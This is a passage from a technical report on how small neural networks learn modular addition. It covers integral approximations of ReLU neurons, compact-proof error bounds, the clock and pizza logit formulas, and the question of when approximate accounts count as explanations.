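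*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends the pattern to a generalised form of modular addition. After training on all input pairs, each neuron's output phase again matched the sum of its input phases, and the neurons covered all the non-trivial frequencies evenly. The paper describes the phases as independent and uniform, as He and colleagues do for wide networks. But the phases may not be fully independent, because the 44 printed neurons are much more balanced at 2φ and 4φ than independent phases would be. A scatter plot or histogram would not show this difference.

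These later papers provide evidence about frequencies and phases rather than the quadrature error. The main evidence on the error is still the 2024 measurement by Yip and colleagues, who computed the sum for every value of a + b. They also derived a bound on the error from the weights alone.

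## Bounding the error without running every input

Running a network on every input gives its exact error, but this takes no understanding of how the network works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) therefore tests an explanation of a network by whether it lets us prove something about the network's performance in fewer steps than running every input would take. Yip and colleagues apply this test to their integral.

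### The compact-proof test

A compact proof consists of a program that reads a network's weights and computes a number, such as 95%, and a mathematical argument that the network's true accuracy is at least that number, whatever the weights are. The argument is short, so the length of the proof is essentially the number of steps the program takes. Gross and colleagues judge a proof by its length and by how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a study of what makes explanations of neural networks good, treats these two measures as tests of an explanation's simplicity and accuracy.

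Two proofs of a network's accuracy require no explanation of how it works. Running every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. Running none proves only that the accuracy is at least 0%, which is true of any network. Gross, interviewed by Filan (2025) in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, pointed out that running some of the inputs gives a bound in between. If a network is perfectly accurate, for example, running half the inputs proves that its accuracy is at least 50%. An explanation has to give a better bound than this for the same amount of computation.

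Gross and colleagues tried the idea on small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running all of the roughly 17 million possible inputs takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. One of their proofs needs about 2²⁵, roughly four million times fewer, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% on average, while the true figure is 99.9%. Gross attributes this saving mainly to the insight that the network finds its answer by attending to a single number. An even shorter proof, with 2²¹ operations, guarantees only 70.2%.

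The guarantee gets weaker because a proof must use a worst-case bound for everything the explanation leaves out. Small leftover weights may cancel each other in practice, but unless the proof shows that they do, the bound must include their effects as if they all pushed towards a wrong answer.

Yip and colleagues object that earlier accounts of ReLU transformers described what the neurons compute by running the model on every input, which saves no computation. With p = 59 and 512 neurons, computing every logit for every input takes 59³ · 512, or about 105 million, multiplications in the output step alone. They aimed for a bound whose computation time grows with the number of neurons plus p, rather than with a product of the two.

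### How the slope limits the error

The errors of 3–5% in the previous section were measured by adding up the rectangles for every value of a + b. The bound instead requires only one fact about the curve that the rectangles approximate.

For the absolute-value part of ReLU, the curve is

h(φ) = |cos(s + φ)| · cos(t + 2φ),

where s depends on the inputs and t on the candidate answer. Its slope is never steeper than 2. By the product rule, the slope is at most |sin(s+φ) · cos(t+2φ)| + 2|cos(s+φ) · sin(t+2φ)|. Doubling the first term can only increase this, and the result is twice the sine of a sum or difference of the two angles, ignoring signs. A sine is at most 1, so the slope is at most 2.

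A neuron's rectangle is as tall as the curve at the neuron's phase, so at a distance x from that phase, the curve can differ from the rectangle's height by at most 2x. Integrating 2x over the rectangle's width gives a bound on its error that depends only on where the rectangle's edges lie relative to the phase.

In this report's own example, a rectangle runs from 0.30 to 0.36 radians. The table gives the limit for two possible positions of the neuron's phase.

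| Neuron's phase | Distances to the two edges | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34, inside the rectangle | 0.04 and 0.02 | 0.04² + 0.02² = 0.0020 |
| 0.40, outside the rectangle | 0.10 and 0.04 | 0.10² − 0.04² = 0.0084 |

With the phase at 0.34 and s = t = 0, the actual error is 0.0008. The formula printed by Yip and colleagues swaps the two cases, adding the squares when the phase is outside and subtracting them when it is inside. They don't say which version produced their published figures.

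A phase can fall outside its own rectangle because the rectangles lie end to end in order of phase. If several rectangles in a row are wider than the gaps between their phases, they push the following ones along the circle.

The second part of the bound covers imperfect phase doubling. If a neuron's output phase is ψ instead of 2φ, its output weight changes by at most |ψ − 2φ|, because a cosine's slope is at most 1. The error is at most the rectangle's width times that difference. For a width of 0.06 and a difference of 0.02 radians, it is at most 0.0012.

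Neither part contains a, b or c, so adding up a few numbers per neuron gives an upper bound on the error for all 205,379 combinations of inputs and candidate answers at once.

### What the bound shows for the trained network

Yip and colleagues tighten the bound further by using the fact that the absolute-value curve repeats every half circle. This lets them fold all the phases into half a circle, where the rectangles are half as wide. At frequency 12, this lowers the total from 0.73 to 0.59.

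They compare their bounds with the error from guessing that every integral is 0. The average error of that guess is the average size of the integral, 0.85 for the absolute value and 0.42 for the whole ReLU. They call a bound non-vacuous if it is smaller than this average error. The last row of the table is this report's conversion of their figures.

| | k = 12 | k = 18 | k = 21 | k = 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
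| Absolute value: rectangles | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Absolute value: phase doubling | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Absolute value: total bound | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Total relative to the trivial guess | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Measured error relative to the trivial guess | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Whole ReLU: total bound | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Total relative to the trivial guess | 1.30 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

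For the absolute value, all four bounds are non-vacuous, but they are roughly 11 to 16 times the measured errors. For the whole ReLU, the bound at frequency 12 is worse than the trivial guess, and the other three are only slightly better. ReLU's integral is half as large as the absolute value's, but its curve can be just as steep.

The comparison is a little harsh on the bounds, since they limit the worst error but are compared with the average error of the trivial guess. The trivial guess's worst error for ReLU is 0.67, and all four bounds are below that.

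Other networks gave similar results. Among the 100 that passed the frequency check, Yip and colleagues report a median bound of 0.40 for the absolute value, again compared with 0.85. This median covers only the frequency groups whose measured errors were all below 0.1, so it describes cases where the integral was already known to fit well.

### Why the bound is so loose

The slope bound assumes that the curve is as steep as possible everywhere and that all the errors add up. But the errors from rectangles that are too high largely cancel the errors from those that are too low. Yip and colleagues say they don't know how to calculate this cancellation efficiently.

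The bound would be loose even if the phases were evenly spaced. By this report's calculation, 128 evenly spaced neurons of equal width would have a slope bound of 18% before folding, although their true error is only 0.06%. Doubling the number of neurons halves the bound but quarters the error of an even grid.

The balance described in the previous section suggests a tighter proof. Measuring the balance at one multiple of φ takes one sum over the neurons, so we can check the lowest multiples, which matter most, and assume the worst case for the rest. For the 44 neurons on the workshop poster, we estimate that checking 20 multiples would give a bound of about 0.25 relative to the trivial guess. The folded slope bound for 44 neurons cannot go below 0.26, even with perfectly placed phases.

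This estimate assumes that the balances not listed in the previous section are typical of random phases. At p = 59, computing the 20 sums takes only slightly less work than calculating the error for all 59 values of a + b, though the difference would grow with p.

### Whether the bound proves that the answers are right

A relative error below 1 shows that the integral describes the neurons better than the trivial guess does. To show that the right answer has the highest logit, the error has to be smaller than the right answer's lead over the other answers. To simplify that comparison, this report gives all four frequencies equal weight and leaves out the pizza factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|.

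If each wave has a height of 1, the right answer has a logit of 4. The strongest wrong candidates are 19 places away from it and have logits of 1.89, so the smallest lead is 2.11. The table shows how much the errors could change that lead.

| Possible change in a lead of 2.11 | Absolute value | Whole ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Measured error | at most 0.3 | at most 0.7 |
| Proven bound, each logit separately | 2.8 | 5.0 |
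| Proven bound, both logits together | 1.4 | 2.4 |

Assuming exact phase doubling, the measured errors are well below the lead. Adding the full allowance for imperfect doubling raises them only to about 0.8 and 1.6.

The proven bound is too large if we apply it to each logit separately, because that allows both logits to be wrong by the full amount in opposite directions. But the same neurons produce both logits, so their errors are related. For two candidates d places apart, the difference between a neuron's output weights is a cosine wave in the phase, with height 2|sin(wd/2)|. At 19 places, the four heights are 0.83, 1.19, 1.36 and 0.53, whereas separate bounds assume 2 for each. These heights halve the possible change to 1.4, which is less than 2.11. For the absolute-value part, the bound then proves that the right answer beats every other candidate, not just those 19 places away.

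This result doesn't extend to the real network. The same calculation for the whole ReLU gives 2.4, more than the lead. With the pizza factor restored, the bound also fails for the absolute value on some inputs. When a and b differ by 4, the wave with frequency 22 almost disappears, and the right answer leads the candidates 20 places away by only 0.34, less than the 0.38 change the bound allows.

### What the bound doesn't cover

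Even for the whole ReLU, the bound covers only part of the network. Yip and colleagues list the terms that a complete bound would have to include:

- the linear half of ReLU at each neuron's main frequency, which integrates to zero but doesn't cancel completely in a finite sum,
- whatever else enters the ReLU, including the neurons' biases and the parts of the input signal that don't fit the main wave,
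- the contributions to the logits from paths that bypass the neurons.

Their separate bound for the whole ReLU covers the first of these, but their main results don't. They also still need a quick way to check that the trained weights have the phases and widths assumed in the bound. To handle the remaining terms, they propose writing every weight matrix as its idealised version plus noise and following the noise through the network. This would run into the main difficulty Gross and colleagues found in their own proofs, which is that the worst case grows quickly when nothing is known about how the noise in different parts of a network combines, even if the actual noise is small.

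In his interview with Filan, Gross described a way to simplify the idealised part of the proof. Because the neurons go round a full circle, changing the inputs or the candidate only shifts the starting point of the integral. This symmetry lets us move all the dependence on a, b and c outside the integral, so we only have to show that the remaining integral is positive. Gross notes that the argument hardly depends on the activation function. The proof would still have to allow for the finite number of neurons and the noise.

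### Proofs of accuracy for related networks

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) goes further and proves bounds on accuracy itself. Its networks have one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, like the network at the start of this report, with a constant added to each output. Their task is to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. The rearrangements form what mathematicians call a group, and addition modulo p is another example. There are 120 rearrangements, and therefore 14,400 input pairs.

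Their program works in four steps:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It finds the right answer's lead in the idealised network.
3. For each input pair, it bounds how far the real network's logits can be from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the pairs for which the lead is larger than that distance. The real network must be right on all of them.

Symmetry is the main reason the error can be bounded without running every input. In the proposed explanation, each group of neurons covers every combination of two vectors from a small set, and changing the inputs only rearranges the combinations. In the idealised network, the correct answer therefore has the same lead on every input pair, so one run is enough to measure it.

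Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. Running every input took 2.20 seconds on average, while their program took 0.75 seconds. The program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, but only 0% for about half. When they inspected the failures, they found that many of the networks did not follow the explanation. Some lacked certain combinations of vectors, and Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate the full sum as Yip and colleagues describe. For the 55 networks with no such deviation, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

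The same symmetry explains the exact ReLU networks described earlier. For rearrangements of five objects, the smallest useful set has five vectors, so 25 neurons cover every combination. For addition modulo a prime p, we calculate that the set needs p vectors, which gives the p² neurons per frequency of the exact clock network, or 3,481 for p = 59. With far fewer neurons, the sum is generally only approximate, so a proof has to bound the error.

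Wu and colleagues also tested an earlier explanation by Stander and colleagues, in which each neuron treats certain blocks of rearrangements alike. It guaranteed only 0% accuracy for every network. Stander and colleagues had supported it by altering trained networks, for example by reversing the sign of some weights, and measuring the effect. Wu and colleagues repeated these experiments on 128 networks that add modulo 53. The explanation cannot apply to them, because addition modulo a prime has no such blocks, yet every alteration changed performance in the same direction as before. For instance, replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss from 0.071 to 0.0045. The experiments therefore couldn't distinguish this explanation from another.

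A failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier explanation contains correct observations and that their program may have derived a looser bound from it than necessary. The same caution applies to the ReLU bound at frequency 12, which is vacuous even though the measured error is small.

### Attempts to automate the proofs

Researchers wrote all these proofs by hand, one task at a time. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to generate them automatically for language models. The method uses a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe a model's activity at several layers as a combination of a few features. The proof bounds how far the model can depart from that description. At each layer, the bound is the error so far multiplied by that layer's steepest slope, plus any new error.

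The main test was on a small language model that writes simple stories. The bounds were non-vacuous within a single layer of neurons but vacuous for the whole model. Gross had predicted in the 2025 interview that the bounds would almost certainly be vacuous, because they become too loose as they pass through the network.

Part of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron, because the nonlinear activation prevents the proof from treating them separately. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature at a neuron averaged 30% of the total feature strength there. Penalizing the other features during training raised this share to 60% and barely reduced how well the crosscoder described the model.

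## What the integral account leaves out

The integral covers only each neuron's main wave. If nothing else mattered, the trained network's logits would follow the pizza formula, but the clock formula fits them better. Yip and colleagues fitted both formulas to the logits of their main network and report the share of variance explained (R²):

| Logits | Clock formula | Pizza formula |
|---|---|---|
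| Whole network | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Absolute-value half of ReLU only | 0.85 | 0.99 |

The integral describes the absolute-value half of ReLU very well, but something else moves the whole network towards the clock. Leaving out the path that bypasses the neurons gives similar values, so that path isn't the cause. Calculations below without a named source are this report's own.

### A second wave at twice the frequency

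Each neuron's input weights also contain weaker waves. Yip and colleagues found that the strongest of these almost always has twice the main frequency. Neurons with main frequency 12 have a second wave at 24, and those with main frequency 22 have one at 15, which is equivalent to 44 when p = 59. The second wave's phase is about twice the main phase plus 180°.

If ε is the height of the second wave relative to the first, the weight for input a is

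cos(wa + φ) − ε cos(2wa + 2φ).

The minus sign comes from the extra 180°. The effect on the logits follows in three steps, with θ = w(a+b)/2 + φ as before:

1. Averaging the weights for a and b gives the pre-activation cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos θ − ε cos(w(a−b)) · cos 2θ.
2. The output weight is cos(2θ − w(a+b−c)). It already has the same frequency in θ as the second wave, so nothing has to double that wave's angle.
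3. Integrating the second wave by itself over all phases gives −(π/2) · ε · cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c)).

If a and b are opposite each other on the circle, the pizza factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| is 0, so the main wave contributes nothing. But cos(w(a−b)) is then −1, so the second wave adds to the right answer's logit. If a = b, the pizza factor is 1 and the second wave reduces that logit.

Step 3 is a simplification, because ReLU acts on the sum of the two waves, not on each one separately. Yip and colleagues write down the combined integral but don't evaluate it. We evaluated it numerically for ε = 0.16. The table gives the height of the answer wave, cos(w(a+b−c)).

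| Pizza factor | Main wave only | Both waves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.251 |
| 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.329 |
| 0.50 | 0.333 | 0.447 |
| 0.75 | 0.500 | 0.468 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.391 |

The second wave makes the height much less dependent on a − b. With ε = 0.16, the clock formula explains 98% of the variance in the logits and the pizza formula 87%, which nearly matches the measured values. A wave of this height accounts for only 2.5% of the variance in the pre-activations, consistent with the earlier finding that one frequency explains over 96% of that variance in most neurons. For the absolute-value half alone, the same model gives 78% for the clock, below the measured 85%, and almost 100% for the pizza.

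Including the second wave helps most where the pizza algorithm is weakest. In the previous section's example, where a and b differed by 4, the right answer scored only 0.34 higher than the candidates 20 places away. With the second wave included at all four frequencies, that gap grows to about 1.07.

The pattern also appears in the other networks that Yip and colleagues trained, where about 84% of neurons have their second-largest wave at twice the main frequency. But it may depend on width, because *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* reports that secondary waves become rarer as networks get wider. If that is true of networks with shared input weights, their logits should move back towards the pizza formula as width increases, unless something else replaces the correction.

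### ReLU's linear half carries the correction

The linear half of ReLU, z/2, contributes nothing at a neuron's main frequency when integrated over all phases. It does pass on the second wave, and it accounts for the entire term in step 3. The absolute value contributes almost nothing to the correction when ε is small, because adding 180° to θ reverses the main wave but leaves the second wave and the output weight unchanged, so the second wave's effects on the absolute value at opposite phases cancel.

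A linear function can do this job because of what needs correcting. The product of cosines in step 3 splits into two waves:

cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c)) = ½ cos(w(2a−c)) + ½ cos(w(2b−c)).

One depends only on a and c, the other only on b and c. These are the waves that cause false peaks at 2a and 2b in the squaring network with three shared phases. The pizza formula contains them too, because

|cos(x/2)| = (2/π) · (1 + ⅔ cos x − (2/15) cos 2x + …), with x = w(a−b).

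The constant term produces the clock formula, and the cos x term produces the false peaks. The second wave cancels the false peaks almost completely at ε = 0.18 and by about nine-tenths at ε = 0.16. The linear half cannot compute the answer wave, which depends on a and b together, but it can remove most of the difference between the pizza and the clock.

The formulas in the paper's Appendix I have the results of the two integrals swapped, with ⅔ of a cosine or sine for the linear half and 0 for the absolute value. The linear half integrates to zero, as the text below the formulas correctly states.

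A later formula in the same appendix has another slip. The correction has the form D cos(w(a−b)) with D negative, which equals 2D cos²(w(a−b)/2) − D. The paper prints 2D² in place of 2D and concludes that the squared term always helps. That term is actually negative, so the correction lowers the lead on easy pairs, where a and b are close together, and raises it on hard ones.

### Are the clock and the pizza one mechanism?

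A network can therefore have both pizza-like neurons and clock-like logits. Zhong and colleagues found a pizza fit of about 99% in a network of the same type, possibly because they restricted the inputs to one circle at a time, which would remove a second wave with a different frequency.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that both kinds of transformer use the same mechanism. They trained 703 networks of each type and recorded the input pair that activated each neuron most strongly. If a neuron's two input phases are equal, that pair lies on the line a = b. With either constant or learned attention, most pairs were close to this line, but with separate input weights they were widely spread.

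They compared these distributions using a distance that is 0 when two distributions are identical. It was 0.034 between constant and learned attention, and 0.17 to 0.20 between either of these and separate input weights. The small difference between the two kinds of attention is still statistically significant.

Other results in the paper give less support to a single mechanism. Zhong and colleagues proposed a measure called gradient symmetricity, which compares how a logit responds to small changes in the two inputs. On this measure, the distance between constant and learned attention is 0.775. The paper describes this as a very strong difference in its table but as small in the text. The paper also finds that some neurons in networks with learned attention receive a wave in a + b before the ReLU acts, so attention has already done part of the multiplication, as Nanda and colleagues' account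 of the clock requires.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also prove that the clock's intermediate representation cannot arise under certain assumptions, one of which is that each pre-activation is a wave in a plus a wave in b. This assumption excludes a product of the two waves from the start, so how well the theorem applies to trained networks depends on how well the assumption fits their neurons. It fits most of the neurons well, but not all.

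The evidence that most neurons share a first step is stronger than the evidence for a single algorithm throughout. The clock and pizza formulas for the logits are better treated as two ends of a range. A shared-phase network with ε = 0 is at the pizza end, and one with ε near 0.18 is close to the clock end. Networks with separate input weights can reach the clock end without a second wave, because averaging over two independent phases removes the dependence on a − b.

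### Separate input weights produce square waves

The ReLU networks in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* have separate input weights, which follow the near-square waves mentioned earlier and take intermediate values only where the wave changes sign. A perfect square wave is the sum of a main cosine at frequency k and smaller waves at 3k, 5k, 7k and so on, with ⅓, ⅕, ⅐ and so on of the main wave's height. In the trained networks, the waves at 3k and 5k grow with width to 0.22 and 0.07 of the main wave's height, while all the others stay at 0.04 to 0.06. The trained waves are therefore squarer than a cosine but still rounded.

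The extra wave is at 3k rather than 2k because of symmetry. With independent phases, a small wave at 2k has no effect on the average contribution, because adding 180° to both phases cancels it. A small wave at 3k does not cancel this way, and with the sign it has in a square wave, it strengthens the answer wave.

The paper compared the shapes in hand-built networks with random phases and p = 97. The output weights were cosines in both cases.

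| Neurons | ReLU, cosine inputs | ReLU, square-wave inputs | Square activation, cosine inputs | Square activation, square-wave inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 36.5% | 44.5% | 95.6% | 80.2% |
| 128 | 74.8% | 79.7% | 99.97% | 98.6% |
| 256 | 97.9% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |

Square waves help ReLU but hurt the square activation. The paper suggests that this is why training favours square waves with ReLU. The penalty on large weights may also contribute, since a square wave gives a ReLU neuron about 6% more useful output on average than a cosine with the same sum of squared weights.

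If the input weights are square waves, so that each is 1 or −1, the pre-activation z can only be 2, 0 or −2, and a neuron is on only when both weights are positive. For those three values, |z| equals z²/2, so the even part of ReLU, |z|/2, is exactly a quarter of the square. ReLU then differs from a scaled square only by its linear part, z/2. With cosine weights, the even part also differs from a scaled square, which is why they need an integral.

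However, the error bound of Yip and colleagues would fail here. It relies on a limited slope, but a neuron with ideal square-wave weights jumps from 0 to 2.

With a fully trained network's frequencies and phases, ideal square waves were almost as accurate as cosines on held-out pairs, at 99.92% compared with 99.96%. The difference was larger just after the network had memorised its training pairs, when square waves did better, at 85.2% compared with 81.0%. Networks trained with GELU, SiLU (a similar smooth function) or a squaring activation did not develop square waves.

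### An exception among odd activations

The same experiments included tanh, one of the odd activations, which did badly on held-back pairs in the tests by Wang and colleagues. Yet the three tanh networks in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* averaged 99.6% accuracy. Their output phases fall into two groups, one near α + β and the other near α + β + 180°. The paper leaves the explanation to future work.

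A constant shift in each neuron's pre-activation could produce both phase groups, because it gives tanh an even part, as it does z³. The useful contribution has the opposite sign to a small shift, so only neurons with a positive shift would need the extra 180°. Replacing the weights with ideal waves reduced the tanh networks to 0.8% accuracy, which is about chance. This would be expected if the replacement removed the shifts, as it did in the main ReLU experiments. Comparing the sign of each neuron's shift with its phase group would test the idea directly.

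### Neurons that do not settle on one frequency

The integral also applies only if each neuron has a single frequency, the same in its input and output weights. In 24 of the 151 networks that Yip and colleagues trained, at least ten neurons had different main frequencies in their input and output weights. A neuron whose second wave has grown larger than its first would count as a mismatch, but it could still supply the correction described above.

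Training doesn't always give a neuron a single frequency. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) proves this for one ReLU neuron trained on every input pair without weight decay. The neuron starts with a positive pre-activation for just one pair, and its output weight for that pair's answer is lower than for the other answers. Training therefore reduces the pre-activation until it reaches zero. The neuron is then off for every pair and receives no more updates, so it keeps weights that contain all frequencies equally. For p = 113, each frequency has 1.8% of the total strength.

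The same happens from starting weights close enough to these, so the probability is above zero. An appendix, which the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol drafted and Memana edited, adds a case in which the neuron stays on but memorises a single pair.

The result disproves a general claim about training, but it has little bearing on wide networks. When p is large, a network is extremely unlikely to start with exactly one active pair. For p = 113 and standard normal starting weights, we put the probability below 10⁻⁶⁰. Other starting points might lead to similar failures. The proof also needs an activation that is exactly zero over a range, which excludes GELU, and it doesn't cover the Adam optimiser. Trained networks contain some neurons without a clear frequency, about 23 of 256 in the ReLU networks of *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, but removing them hardly changes accuracy.

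### The approximate-coset reading

Another interpretation of the same neurons starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, which says that a number's remainders after division by pairwise coprime numbers determine its remainder after division by their product. On a 12-hour clock, 7 is the only hour that leaves remainder 1 after division by 3 and remainder 3 after division by 4. The hours 1, 4, 7 and 10, which all leave remainder 1 after division by 3, form a coset. A wave with frequency 4 has the same value at all four hours, so a neuron with that frequency responds identically to them.

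If p is prime, no wave repeats exactly like this, but some numbers still get nearly equal weights. For p = 59 and k = 12, adding 5 moves the wave by 60/59 of a turn, so 0, 5, 10 and 15 get similar weights. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* calls such a set of numbers an approximate coset. In its account, each neuron responds to one approximate coset, and neurons with different frequencies together narrow the candidates to the right answer.

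The main theorem behind this reading is that first-layer neurons with cosine weights activate only for approximate cosets that contain the right answer. This comes close to restating that the weights are cosines. According to the paper's proof, every sinusoidal function satisfies the theorem, and the paper's definition allows an approximate coset to include all the numbers. Up to this point, the coset and integral readings describe the same waves.

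In the integral, with evenly spread phases, half of the active neurons have a negative output weight for the right answer, and together they cancel about 29% of what the other half adds. The coset reading instead suggests that an active neuron supports the right answer. The negative contributions are essential to the calculation, but a list of the numbers each neuron responds to would not show them.

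### Where the two readings predict different things

The integral treats one frequency at a time and doesn't say how many a network should use. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* proves that the number needs to grow only with the logarithm of p. With m random frequencies, the right answer leads every other candidate by more than δm with probability at least ρ if

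m > 2 ln(p/(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For p = 59, δ = 0.1 and ρ = ½, four frequencies are enough, the same number as in Yip and colleagues' main network. A modulus a hundred times larger needs eight. But the proof adds up clock waves of equal height and doesn't use cosets, so it supports the integral reading just as well.

The paper leaves open how many neurons each frequency needs, and describes the question as likely to require careful arguments about ReLU. The integral addresses this question directly, because the error depends on the number and arrangement of the phases.

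Neither reading explains why networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs learn about p/2 frequencies, while those with a learned embedding or another layer learn only a handful. The paper first reported this difference and describes its cause as unknown.

A composite modulus should distinguish the readings better than a prime one, because it allows exact cosets. The paper reports that networks trained to add modulo 66 disproportionately learned frequencies that share a factor with 66, and it presents this as strong evidence for its reading. But the networks often learned only one such frequency, which can't identify the answer by itself. With frequency 6 alone, for instance, candidate answers 11 apart always get the same logit.

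The integral reading can account for the preference too. At frequency 6, the wave takes only 11 different values, so 11 evenly spaced phases make a ReLU network match the pizza formula exactly at that frequency. The coset construction in the paper also uses 11 neurons for this case, one for each coset. That construction gives each neuron a constant that keeps it off unless the answer is in its coset, but the integral needs no such constant. At p = 97, the constants in trained ReLU networks are only about 2% of the height of the waves, which favours the integral. Measuring them at frequency 6 in networks that add modulo 66 would be a fairer test.

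## Whether an approximate account is a full explanation

Researchers have more than once described their account of these networks as complete. Gromov claimed "complete interpretability" for squaring networks, based on a formula he called approximate. Yip and colleagues offered an "end-to-end interpretation" of the ReLU network in their workshop paper, but in their later paper they described their analysis up to that point as "importantly incomplete", because the clock formula fitted the logits better than the pizza formula.

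The disagreement is partly about the networks and partly about what an explanation must do. Calculations below without a named source were made for this report.

### Does resembling a formula show that a network uses it?

Gromov derived his formula from the task, not by fitting it to trained weights. Training then produced similar weights with every optimiser he tried. This match is better evidence for the formula than a curve fitted afterwards would be, because he had little room to adjust it. *Evaluating Explanations* calls such an account hard to vary, meaning that no small edit raises its score, which is the log probability the account gives to the data minus the account's complexity. Gromov's phase condition is a good example, because adding a fixed angle to every output phase would move the peak away from the right answer.

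Yip and colleagues reply that weights with roughly one frequency per neuron don't show how the network combines them. This understates Gromov's evidence, since he also measured the phase condition. But the two findings together are not enough, because the two-neuron network described earlier meets both conditions and still cannot add. The missing step is to check that the other eight waves cancel in the trained weights.

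Gromov's plots suggest that the unwanted terms cancel better in the trained network than his formula predicts. For p = 97, he plotted the logit for the answer 6 across all input pairs and broke the plot down into waves. In the trained network, he found only the peaks for a + b = 6, while the formula with random phases also produced weak peaks for 2a = 6, 2b = 6 and a − b = 6. The trained network's input weights were less concentrated on single frequencies than the formula's, which he attributes to noise that more training and more data reduce. The formula therefore leaves out both the favourable arrangement of the phases and the noise.

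In a network with one hidden layer, the weights and the activation determine every output, so there is no further mechanism to discover. Whether the network "uses" the formula depends on how much the differences between the trained and ideal weights affect the logits. With the square activation, this effect is easy to calculate for the main waves. Their exact contribution to every logit is given by nine sums per frequency, one for each wave in the expansion, whatever the neurons' phases and heights. For 500 neurons, the sums have about 4,500 terms in total. If the formula describes the network well, the sum for the answer wave is large and the other eight are close to zero. Gromov doesn't report these sums.

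### What a loose bound shows

Yip and colleagues instead apply the compact-proof test, which measures how much an account reduces the work of checking the network. An advantage of this test is that an approximate account counts as partial understanding, and a better account gives a tighter bound or a shorter proof.

But a short description isn't always enlightening. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, accept that understanding involves compression but point out that a zip file is not obviously easier to understand than the original file. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs didn't lead to qualitatively new insights.

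It is also unclear what a loose bound means. Yip and colleagues say that their bounds are far from the measured errors because "we don't completely understand numerical integration", but this is only part of the reason. For a perfectly even grid of 128 neurons, the slope method gives a bound of 18%, about 300 times the true error. We know everything about that grid, so the gap comes entirely from the method.

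Before folding, and without the allowance for imperfect phase doubling, the corresponding bounds for the trained network are 52–69%. Most of the increase over 18% comes from uneven phases and widths. The slope method treats all of this unevenness as harmful, but in the 44 neurons printed on the workshop poster, the most damaging imbalances almost cancel. Someone who doesn't know about this cancellation lacks a fact about the network as well as a better proof.

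This suggests that some understanding was missing if adding a fact about the weights improves the bound, and that the technique was weak if better mathematics applied to the same facts improves it. Both seem to be true for the ReLU network.

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case proofs with estimates for the typical case. Such estimates could be much closer to the measured errors, but they would depend on what we take to be typical. If we assumed random phases, we would expect errors about ten times as large as the measured ones, so even a typical-case estimate has to account for how the phases are arranged.

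With squaring neurons, this problem doesn't arise for the main waves, because the nine sums give the error exactly, without a worst-case allowance. The activation therefore affects both how large the error is and how hard it is to explain.

### Leaving out what makes no difference

Scientists often use descriptions that they know to be inaccurate. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, give the example of the ideal gas law, which is not quite right for any real gas but is extremely useful. They explain the law as an approximation, which treats the collisions between particles as frictionless and elastic, followed by an abstraction, which replaces the particles' energies with a temperature. The integral account similarly ignores the minor waves and treats the phases as continuous, then replaces more than a hundred neurons with a single wave.

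Beckers and colleagues define the error of such a description by comparing two routes from the same starting point:

1. Change something in the detailed model, run it, and translate the result into the terms of the simple model.
2. Translate the change into the terms of the simple model first, and then run the simple model.

Here the detailed model is the network, the simple model is a logit formula, and the background conditions are the input pairs. The error is the largest distance between the two models' results over all permitted changes and input pairs. If the error is zero, the abstraction is exact.

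The definition lets the user choose the distance because researchers care about different things. Whether an idealisation is accurate depends on what we compare. For any network that adds correctly modulo an odd prime, the pizza formula has zero error if we compare only the answers and don't change the network, but it has a positive error if we compare logits.

Whether the pizza formula is exact also depends on which changes to the network we allow. If we allow restricting the network to one circle, as Zhong and colleagues did, the formula isn't exact even for the network's answers, because the restricted network got most pairs wrong.

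Idealisation is best justified when the omitted parts don't affect the behaviour we want to explain. Yip and colleagues say that their network would work with the absolute-value half of ReLU alone, and the activation swap by He and colleagues supports this. We can therefore leave out the linear half and the correction it carries when explaining how such a network gets the right answers.

That correction matters for the logits of many input pairs. At p = 59, the pizza factor is below a quarter for about one pair in six at each frequency, and without the correction, the account would underestimate that frequency's contribution for all these pairs. Beckers and colleagues note that an abstraction may exclude rare situations, as the gas law excludes gases that are not in equilibrium, but these pairs are too common to exclude for that reason.

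### A nearly perfect squaring network

Beckers and colleagues also warn that the size of an error in the detailed model may be unrelated to the size of the error it causes in the simple one. In the exact squaring network, the two can differ greatly.

Take the six squaring neurons with the phase pairs given earlier, whose logits are exactly 3 cos(w(a+b−c)). Now add a small wave at twice the frequency to the input weights, so that the weight for input a becomes

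cos(wa + α) + ε cos(2wa + 2α),

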